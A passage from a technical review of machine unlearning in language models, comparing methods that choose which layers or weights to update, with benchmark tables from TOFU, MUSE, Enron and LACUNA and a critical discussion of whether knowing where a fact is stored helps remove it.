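| NPO | 0.859 | 0.945 | 0.394 | 0.545 |
| SimNPO | 0.875 | 0.940 | 0.003 | 0.112 |
| RMU | 0.942 | 0.937 | 0.088 | 0.394 |

GradDiff raises the forget loss and lowers the retain loss, SimNPO is a simpler version of negative preference optimisation (NPO), and RMU pushes hidden states at one layer towards a random direction. The gains in utility for the first three methods are large and consistent, but those in forget quality are less certain. NPO's original result averaged 0.24 over three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.17, so its gain of 0.15 could be chance. GradDiff still fails to forget by any usual standard.

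For the first three methods, the test both moves the loss from the output to the middle of the model and uses a different layer for each input. A single middle layer might have protected utility just as well. Only RMU already used a middle layer, and choosing that layer by input improved its forgetting but not its utility.

### Survival after rounding

Ranjan and colleagues give another reason to concentrate an update in a few layers. Developers often round weights to 8 or 4 bits to save memory, and this rounding can undo small changes. If the allowed values are 0.1 apart, changing a weight from 0.52 to 0.54 has no effect after rounding, because both round to 0.5, but changing it to 0.58 does, because that rounds to 0.6. Concentrating the update makes larger changes to fewer weights, and these should survive rounding more often.

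GROM's results fit this argument. Rounding the weights to 4 bits raised its score for reciting the Harry Potter novels only from 2.4 to 2.9, but raised SimNPO's from 0 to 72.5. TULIP, which can change many layers, held up at 8 bits, but its forget quality fell from 0.89 to 0.30 at 4 bits. However, these methods differ in much more than the number of layers they change.

The evidence for FOM-UL is weaker. Its overlap with forgotten text roughly doubled at 4 bits, from 1.24 to 2.44, about the same as a competing method (2.42). Ranjan and colleagues report that the typical change was 1.18 times half a rounding step, but also that only 5.6% of the changed weights moved by at least half a step. If the typical change is a median, as they define it, at least half of those weights should have moved that far.

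### The disagreement on depth

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PrivUn*, favour an intermediate depth. They trained Llama-3.2-3B on the Enron emails, a public collection of company correspondence, and tried to remove personal details such as email addresses. Their own method trains the hidden states, from a chosen layer up to the output, to match those of the model before it saw the emails. Afterwards, they fine-tuned the model on 50 examples and counted how many details it gave away. With 20% of the details known to the developer, these were the results:

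| First layer matched, of 28 | Recovered, known details | Recovered, unknown details |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 47.80% | 47.76% |
| 20 | 34.14% | 30.39% |
| 24 | 49.14% | 48.18% |

Starting at layer 20 also kept the model's score on news questions at 27.7, compared with 27.4 before unlearning. RMU allowed less recovery (about 18% to 20%) but cut that score to 8.4. Layer 20 had a large advantage, but the comparison covered three starting points in one model. The method also needs a copy of the model from before it learned the unwanted data.

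Other work favours much earlier layers. A 2025 entry to SemEval, a language-processing competition, updated layers 0 to 5 after causal tracing. This method restores one hidden state at a time in a disrupted run to see which ones bring back the right answer. In experiments with sparse autoencoders, which split hidden states into separate features, layer 3 of the model gemma-2b-it gave the strongest results.

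| Work | Favoured depth | What changes | Basis for the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemEval entry | Layers 0–5 | Weights | Causal tracing |
| Sparse autoencoders | Layer 3 | Activations | Strongest effect |
| Ranjan and colleagues | Middle to late | Weights | Gradient ratio |
| Batorski and colleagues | Last 4 to 6 layers | Weights | Direct attribution |
| Kim and colleagues | Varies by input | Weights, by a loss on hidden states | Logit lens |
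| Chen and colleagues | From layer 20 of 28 | Weights, by a loss on hidden states | Recovery after fine-tuning |

The sparse-autoencoder result isn't comparable with the others, because that method changes activations while the model runs and leaves the weights unchanged. Changing activations at layer 3 affects all the later layers, so it can have a strong effect even if the knowledge is elsewhere. A loss on hidden states does change weights, and matching hidden states at layer 20 can change the weights of every layer below it, so Chen and colleagues' result doesn't mean that a developer should freeze layers 0 to 19.

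The objective probably explains part of the remaining disagreement, since GROM's best depth changes with it. For TOFU and MUSE, the edit pushes hidden states away from the output rows of forgotten tokens. Those rows have a direct meaning at the end of the model, but layer 2 may use the same directions for something unrelated. The finding that early edits destroy utility comes from this kind of edit.

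To remove hazardous biological knowledge, Batorski and colleagues pushed hidden states at layer 8 of 32 towards a random direction. They chose that layer by convention, not by their score. Accuracy on questions about hazardous biology fell from 73% to 29%, near the 25% expected from guessing, while MMLU accuracy fell from 65% to 55%. Their best version for removing single facts changed only the output matrix, so the last layer is a reasonable choice in that setting.

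The benchmarks also differ in the kind of knowledge they test and how they measure success. TOFU tests knowledge of invented authors, MUSE also tests whether a model recites long passages, and the Enron test checks for isolated personal details. In the Enron test, raising the forget loss cut direct answers to 0.5%, but fine-tuning brought recovery back to 54%. A developer who measured only direct answers would have had no reason to try updating layers at a different depth.

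Causal tracing shows where information passes through the model, but that may not be the best place to remove it. Tests where we already know where the information is stored can distinguish the two.

### Controls with random layers

GROM's rule has been tested against a random choice of the same number of layers, with one draw per benchmark. The main comparisons for SLUG, FOM-UL, QR-Erase, TULIP and PrivUn lack this random control. FOM-UL compares its selected layers with an equal number of early layers, four, but these were deliberately chosen as a poor set. QR-Erase compares its selected layers with all layers, so the number of layers changes along with the selection.

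One random draw is a very small sample of the 4,368 ways to choose five layers out of 16. With 20 draws, a rule no better than chance would beat them all about once in 21 tries. The 20 extra GROM edits on the smaller model would take around ten minutes, plus evaluation time. Random runs of neighbouring layers would be a fairer control than scattered layers, because GROM always selects neighbouring layers.

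TULIP needs a different control because it has no fixed set of layers. Kim and colleagues could shuffle the boundaries among the forgotten tokens, so that each layer is used as often as before but is no longer matched to its input. If TULIP did better with the original boundaries than with the shuffled ones, the gain would have to come from matching layers to inputs.

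## Tests in which the storage location is known

Rules that choose layers or weights by locating knowledge assume that finding where a network stores something shows where to change it. *Thesis Proposal* (Bronec and Helcl, 2026), for instance, proposes limiting damage to language models by editing only the layers that contain the unwanted knowledge. The experiments with random masks in image classifiers gave some reason to doubt this assumption, but they couldn't show whether the selected masks had found the right weights.

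Testing the assumption is hard because nobody knows where an ordinary network stores a given fact. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) point out in *LACUNA* that it is circular to treat the weights picked by one attribution method as the true location and score other methods against them, because this measures only whether the methods agree. Two methods that favour neurons with large outputs would agree closely even if the fact were stored elsewhere.

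According to *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025), which summarises earlier benchmarks, removing the neurons that contribute to one memorised passage often affects other passages too.

To know which weights store a set of facts, researchers choose the weights before training the network on those facts. They freeze all the other weights and use invented facts, which can't have been in the network's earlier training data.

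### Where a fact passes and where to edit it

The best-known challenge to the assumption came before these experiments and concerned editing facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compared causal tracing with the success of edits, one fact at a time. Their tracing score is the share of the right answer's lost probability that returns when they restore part of a disrupted run:

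$$\frac{p_{\text{restored}}-p_{\text{disrupted}}}{p_{\text{original}}-p_{\text{disrupted}}}$$

If disruption cuts the probability of "Seattle" from 0.92 to 0.00 and restoring some layers brings it back to 0.46, those layers score 0.5.

One test used 652 facts that GPT-J, a language model with six billion weights, completed correctly. ROME, an editing method, replaced each fact with a false one by changing one matrix in one layer. If tracing showed where to edit, edits at a layer should work best for facts with high tracing scores there. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, the correlation between tracing score and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing score raised this to 94.8%.

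These percentages partly reflect how easy the edits were. ROME's average success was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so failures at the last layer probably account for much of the variance, leaving little for tracing to explain. But the result also held for other editing methods and goals, including lowering the probability of the true answer, which is close to unlearning. Across all combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

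Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that other layers supply. But causal tracing examines hidden states rather than weights, so a better way of locating facts could still be useful. Only a test in which the storage location is known can rule that out.

### The true region against another region

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, ran such a test with the invented authors of TOFU. Their unit is the value vector, the set of weights through which one neuron in a feed-forward layer writes to the hidden state. The experiment had three steps:

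1. Fine-tune all the weights of a language model on 90% of the authors. This model is the retrained reference.
2. Pick a random 10% of the value vectors and train only those on the other 10% of the authors, the forget set.
3. Unlearn the forget set by updating either that true region or another random 10% of the value vectors, chosen from outside it.

The random region excludes the true one, so it is also certain to be wrong.

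Lee and colleagues measured memory by extraction strength, which depends on how much of an answer the model must be given before it can complete the rest. If it needs the first five of 20 tokens, the extraction strength is 1 − 5/20 = 0.75. Comparing two methods at a single point can mislead if one has forgotten more, so they blended the weights of the original and unlearned models in steps of 5%, plotted forgetting against retention for each blend, and computed the area under the curve. They also recorded forget quality when the model's utility had fallen to 95% of its original value. Higher is better for both the area and forget quality.

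| Objective | Model | Area, wrong region | Area, true region | Forget quality, wrong region | Forget quality, true region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGA | Llama 8B | 0.586 | 0.593 | −10.33 | −10.00 |
| WGA | OLMo 7B | 0.609 | 0.605 | −13.88 | −13.77 |
| NPO | Llama 8B | 0.625 | 0.619 | −9.45 | −8.56 |
| NPO | OLMo 7B | 0.638 | 0.639 | −14.19 | −14.33 |
| DPO | Llama 8B | 0.497 | 0.492 | −13.26 | −13.60 |
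| DPO | OLMo 7B | 0.561 | 0.568 | −13.62 | −13.52 |
| RMU | Llama 8B | 0.506 | 0.502 | −13.75 | −13.64 |
| RMU | OLMo 7B | 0.437 | 0.439 | −12.95 | −13.62 |

WGA raises the forget loss, giving more weight to tokens that the model predicts confidently, and DPO trains the model to prefer answers such as "I don't know". Updating the true region gave better results in nine of the 16 comparisons, about what chance would give. The p-values range from 0.31 to 0.72. A repeat with invented personal records gave areas of 0.482 for the true region and 0.473 for the wrong one, a difference that is also consistent with chance.

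With five runs per setting, large p-values can't prove that the regions are equivalent. But the average gap in area was never more than 0.018, so a large advantage for the true region is unlikely.

The forget-quality scores are negative, so they must be logarithms of the p-values that TOFU normally reports. The benchmark's threshold of 0.1 is −1 in base 10 or −2.3 in natural logarithms, and the best score in the table is −8.56. At this level of utility, updating either region left the network far from matching the retrained reference, so the comparison is between two incomplete removals.

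Lee and colleagues also considered whether training on final outputs was too indirect for targeting the right location to help. They then trained the chosen region to reproduce the reference model's feed-forward outputs at every layer. Updating wrong regions reproduced those outputs about as well as updating the true one.

#### Cancelling a fact from elsewhere

Updating the wrong weights can still produce the intended output. For example, suppose two neurons respond in the same way to a question and add amounts $a$ and $b$ in the same direction, so that later layers receive only the sum $a+b$.

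| Stage | $a$ | $b$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning the fact | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| After learning it through $a$ | 1.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Unlearned through $a$ | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Unlearned through $b$ | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |

Both repairs restore the original sum, so no test of the model's answers can distinguish them. But after the repair through $b$, $a$ still has the value it got from the forget set, and further training that moves $b$ back towards 1 will bring the fact back. Real neurons overlap only partly, but a model can combine hundreds of thousands of them.

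Lee and colleagues' experiment is good evidence that a developer can suppress an answer without updating the weights where it was learned. It doesn't show whether the repair lasts, because they didn't run a relearning test.

#### Existing localization methods against random choice

In a separate test on ordinarily trained models, Lee and colleagues compared randomly chosen value vectors with the top 10% under each of three existing rules. One rule ranks neurons by activation, and the other two, MemFlex and WAGLE, use gradients from both the forget and retain sets. With NPO as the objective, random selection scored best on both measures for both models. Its area on OLMo was 0.582, compared with 0.542 for the best of the three rules, but its lead on Llama was only 0.529 to 0.525.

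The original version of WAGLE selects individual weights, so scoring whole value vectors might have put it at a disadvantage. Lee and colleagues repeated the test with the original version, which updates 80% of the weights, and random selection still scored slightly higher (0.536 against 0.532). WAGLE had a slightly larger area in two other variations, but its forget quality was lower than random selection's every time.

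### Updating exactly the right weights

LACUNA gives finer control over where facts are stored and adds a relearning test. Boglioni and colleagues continued pretraining two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, on ordinary text mixed with details of 1,200 invented people. They divided the people into six groups and assigned each group a separate random 5% of the weights outside the embeddings, the normalisation layers and the last two blocks. Text about a person updated only the weights assigned to that person's group, while ordinary text updated all the weights.

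Three groups form the forget set and three form the retain set. Each group has its own 5% of the eligible weights, so each set has a separate 15%. A 5% share was close to the minimum, because neither model memorised the details well enough to be useful with 1% or 2%.

#### The precision score

Boglioni and colleagues measure how well an unlearning method targets the forget mask, the set of weights known to store the data being removed. In its simplest form, their precision score is the probability that a random weight inside the mask changed more than a random weight outside it. If two weights inside changed by 0.5 and 0.2, and three outside by 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, the inside weight changed more in five of the six pairs, so the precision is 0.83. If the changes are unrelated to the mask, the expected precision is 0.5.

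One study compared three methods with an oracle that uses the GradDiff objective and may change only the weights in the forget mask. SimNPO updates the whole model, AlphaEdit edits layers 4 to 8, and MemFlex updates the modules it selects by gradient. For email addresses in the smaller model, the oracle had a precision of 0.915, compared with 0.515 for SimNPO and 0.500 for both AlphaEdit and MemFlex.

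The oracle has high precision by design, because it can't change anything outside the mask. Its score would be below 1 if about 17% of the weights inside the mask also hadn't moved.

The low scores also need careful interpretation because the masks scatter single weights at random. Every layer and neuron contains about the same share of true weights, so a rule that selects whole layers would score about 0.5 whichever layers it selected. The benchmark can test whether an update finds scattered weights, but it can't test a rule for choosing layers.

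#### Forgetting, retention and utility

These are averages over the benchmark's four kinds of detail: email addresses, phone numbers, birth cities and driver's licence numbers. "Recalled" is the share of answer tokens that the model ranks first when given the correct preceding tokens. The last column is the change in percentage points.

| Model | Method | Forgotten details recalled | Retained details recalled | Probability of retained answers | MMLU |
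|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | AlphaEdit | 56.0% | 73.5% | 10.7% | −0.1 |
| 1B | MemFlex | 9.6% | 98.4% | 14.8% | −1.4 |
| 1B | SimNPO | 6.8% | 93.2% | 85.6% | −2.0 |
| 1B | Oracle | 2.0% | 100.0% | 99.8% | −0.9 |
| 7B | AlphaEdit | 31.9% | 55.7% | 0.9% | +0.2 |
| 7B | MemFlex | 3.0% | 100.0% | 8.6% | 0.0 |
| 7B | SimNPO | 4.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | −27.9 |
| 7B | Oracle | 3.2% | 100.0% | 99.8% | −0.6 |

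The oracle is the only method that does well in every column. MemFlex still ranks the right tokens first but gives them much lower probabilities, and the effect compounds over a whole answer. An answer of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.7, has a probability of only 0.08%. In the larger model, SimNPO forgets the targeted personal details and retains the others well, but the general knowledge score falls by 28 points.

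That loss may be partly due to tuning. Boglioni and colleagues chose the settings on held-out personal details, and SimNPO's learning rate was the same on both models, while the oracle's was half as large on the bigger one. Freezing 85% of the eligible weights probably also protects general knowledge, regardless of which weights are frozen.

#### Relearning

Boglioni and colleagues tested whether the forgotten details would return by fine-tuning each unlearned model on other people's details, which the model had memorised but which were in neither the forget set nor the retain set. They then asked about each of 100 forgotten people up to 200 times and counted the people whose details leaked at least once. For email addresses, the oracle leaked least and SimNPO second least, while a large part of the forget set came back after AlphaEdit and MemFlex.

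The advantage did not hold in every case. SimNPO resisted the attack as well as the oracle did for phone and licence numbers, and MemFlex leaked no phone numbers in the larger model. The attack was also mild, because the fine-tuning trains small add-ons in only the last two blocks. The larger model leaked much less under every method, and Boglioni and colleagues can't tell whether it had forgotten more thoroughly or the attack was too weak to work on it.

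Boglioni and colleagues conclude that precise targeting can make unlearning more robust. The relearning results fit the two-neuron example, where only the repair through $a$ removes what training put there. But the oracle differs from the other methods in objective and settings as well as location. The comparison lacks a control that applies GradDiff to a random 15% of the weights that no group used. If that control leaked as little as the oracle, knowing the location would have contributed nothing.

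### When the storage site is the worse place to update

Qian and colleagues compared two possible storage sites while holding the objective fixed. They trained invented facts into Qwen2.5-7B either through its ordinary weights (the backbone) or through low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds a pair of small matrices beside a frozen one. They then tested whether a localization score could identify the site without information about unlearning. The score's AUROC, the same kind of pairwise probability as LACUNA's precision, was 0.981.

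They then used NPO to unlearn 36 facts at each site, with the same batches, the same number of steps and about six million weights each time. Unlearning worked better at the LoRA site for 35 of the facts. It worked better at the site that stored the fact for only 17 (47%).

LoRA's dominance almost forces the 47% agreement, so that figure doesn't prove that location carries no information. If each site stored 18 of the facts, as the paper's 18 matched pairs suggest, then with 35 wins for LoRA, the better site must match the storage site for either 19 facts (if the one exception was stored in the backbone) or 17 (if it was stored in LoRA). The experiment refutes the rule "always update the storage site" by showing that one site can be better almost regardless of where the facts are. It provides little evidence about two regions of the same kind, the case that Lee and colleagues tested.

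It is unclear whether LoRA's advantage was larger for the facts it stored. The correlation between the localization score and the size of the advantage was −0.23, which could easily be chance with 36 facts.

### Scoring the effect of the update

If storage is a poor guide, a rule can instead estimate what the planned update would do. Qian and colleagues' Intervention Score starts from the direction $u$ in which the unlearning objective would first move the weights, so that a small step subtracts $\eta u$. For a group of weights $g$ and a diagnostic loss $q$, the predicted effect per unit step is

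$$E_q=-\,u_g\cdot\nabla_g\ell_q$$

There are four diagnostic losses: on the forget set, on the retain set, on other behaviour that needs protection and on neutral text. The group's score combines its four predicted effects:

$$\text{score}=\frac{E_{\text{forget}}-\max(0,\,E_{\text{retain}},\,E_{\text{protected}})}{\epsilon+|E_{\text{neutral}}|}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant. The numerator is the predicted forgetting minus the worse of the two kinds of damage. The denominator penalises groups whose update would change the model's behaviour in general.

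Take a group of two weights with $u=(-2,1)$. If the forget-loss gradient is $(3,0)$, the predicted effect is $-(3\times(-2)+0\times 1)=6$, so the update should raise the forget loss. Gradients of $(1,1)$ for the retain loss, $(0,1)$ for the protected loss and $(1,0)$ for the neutral loss give effects of 1, −1 and 2:

| Group | Forget | Retain | Protected | Neutral | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
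| A | 6 | 1 | −1 | 2 | (6 − 1)/2 = 2.5 |
| B | 6 | 5 | 0 | 2 | (6 − 5)/2 = 0.5 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 1/0.1 = 10 |

A rule based only on the forget set would rank A and B equally, but the Intervention Score ranks A higher because it does less damage. C ranks first even though it produces only a sixth as much forgetting as A, because its neutral effect is close to zero. Like other ratio scores, the Intervention Score can give high ranks to groups that have little effect.

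The ranking depends on the objective through $u$. In one test, the selections under NPO and SimNPO had only about a quarter of their weights in common.

#### Margins over ten selection rules

Qian and colleagues compared their method with ten other rules on data from TOFU, using Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 2B. Each rule selected about six million weights, in the same units that Lee and colleagues used. The outcome is forgetting minus damage, and a positive margin favours the Intervention Score:

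| Other rule | Margin, NPO | Margin, SimNPO |
|---|---|---|
| GRAIL | +0.002 | +0.001 |
| FILA | +0.003 | −0.001 |
| Random | +0.005 | +0.007 |
| AP-MLP | +0.030 | +0.098 |
| Storage | +0.033 | +0.162 |
| Activation-Down | +0.040 | +0.149 |
| Activation | +0.041 | +0.155 |
| MemFlex | +0.095 | +0.210 |
| Projected Causal | +0.111 | +0.132 |
| WAGLE | +0.136 | +0.298 |

Nineteen of the 20 margins are positive, but random selection is within 0.007 of the new method and beats seven of the other nine rules, including the one that selects by storage location, under both objectives.

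The margins also include the effect of a second step, which can swap up to 10% of the selected groups after 160 of the 200 training steps. When a short trial looks promising, the method runs five versions to the end and keeps the one with the best final score. This choice uses the same measure as the table, so the step cannot lower the reported score. Without the second step, the lead over random selection shrinks to 0.003 under NPO and 0.002 under SimNPO, and both GRAIL and FILA overtake the method under SimNPO. The two parts of each margin come from different runs, so Qian and colleagues treat the totals as descriptive.

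#### The same rules on LACUNA

On the larger LACUNA model, random selection ranked ninth of the ten rules under NPO and last under SimNPO. The order of the other rules changed with the objective. Projected Causal fell from first under NPO to eighth under SimNPO, while FILA rose from eighth to second. With the second step included, the Intervention Score beat all three rules chosen for direct comparison under each objective, by 0.43 to 0.85 with NPO and 0.50 to 0.57 with SimNPO.

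Storage location can't explain why random selection did worse here. Because the masks are random, a neuron whose value vector has 4,000 weights will have about 600 of them in the forget mask, give or take 23. All the neurons therefore have almost the same share of their weights in the mask, yet some were clearly better to update than others. This is stronger evidence than the 17 of 36 result that where data is stored and which weights to update are separate questions, although Qian and colleagues don't make this argument.

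The method did less well with GradDiff. Five of eight other rules had higher average scores, and Projected Causal led the method by 7.1 points on a scale where most methods scored about 100. Birth cities caused most of this gap. Without them the two methods were level, and Projected Causal was slightly ahead when Qian and colleagues repeated the test with new random seeds.

### Does knowing the location help?

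There is no sign that targeting the known storage location helps suppress answers. Lee and colleagues have the cleanest comparison because they varied only the region being updated, and they found no reliable gain under WGA, NPO, DPO or RMU. Qian and colleagues' results with NPO support the same conclusion.

The only evidence that updating the known storage location makes removal last comes from LACUNA's results with a single objective, GradDiff, and those results lack a control for location. A relearning test on Lee and colleagues' models and a GradDiff run in LACUNA on weights outside that location would do much to settle the question.

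The oracle may also have done so well because of where the retained data was stored. In LACUNA, the details to keep have their own weights, so an update confined to the forget mask can't change those weights. Lee and colleagues trained the retained authors into the whole model, including the region they later trained on the forget set. Updating this true region therefore risks damaging knowledge of the retained authors, just as updating any other region does.

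#### Artificial and natural storage

Ordinary training is closer to the second arrangement. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes knowledge in large language models as highly distributed and entangled across layers, so updating only a few weights may not remove it completely. Memorised labels in image classifiers were also spread over many layers. If ordinary models store knowledge this way, LACUNA's oracle shows what would be possible in a model with unusually concentrated storage, and no localization method could match that result in an ordinary model.

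Random placement could also make location look less useful than it is. Ordinary training on a fact changes the weights with the largest gradients most, and those may also be the weights that respond best to an unlearning objective. Picking the storage weights at random removes this link between where a fact is stored and which weights respond best. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their result may not apply to models trained without restrictions. They chose 10% because training that share of the value vectors worked about as well as training all the weights, but this doesn't show that the facts were stored where unrestricted training would have put them.

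Boglioni and colleagues checked for one sign of artificial storage by training a classifier to predict which weights belonged to a mask from their values. It did little better than guessing (an F1 score of 0.485 against 0.438). The chosen weights therefore don't look unusual individually, though they could still work together in unusual ways.

Boglioni and colleagues suggest that developers who must train on sensitive data could confine it to chosen weights during training. As with example-tied dropout, the developer would then know which weights to update without a selection rule, but would have to decide before training which data might need removing.
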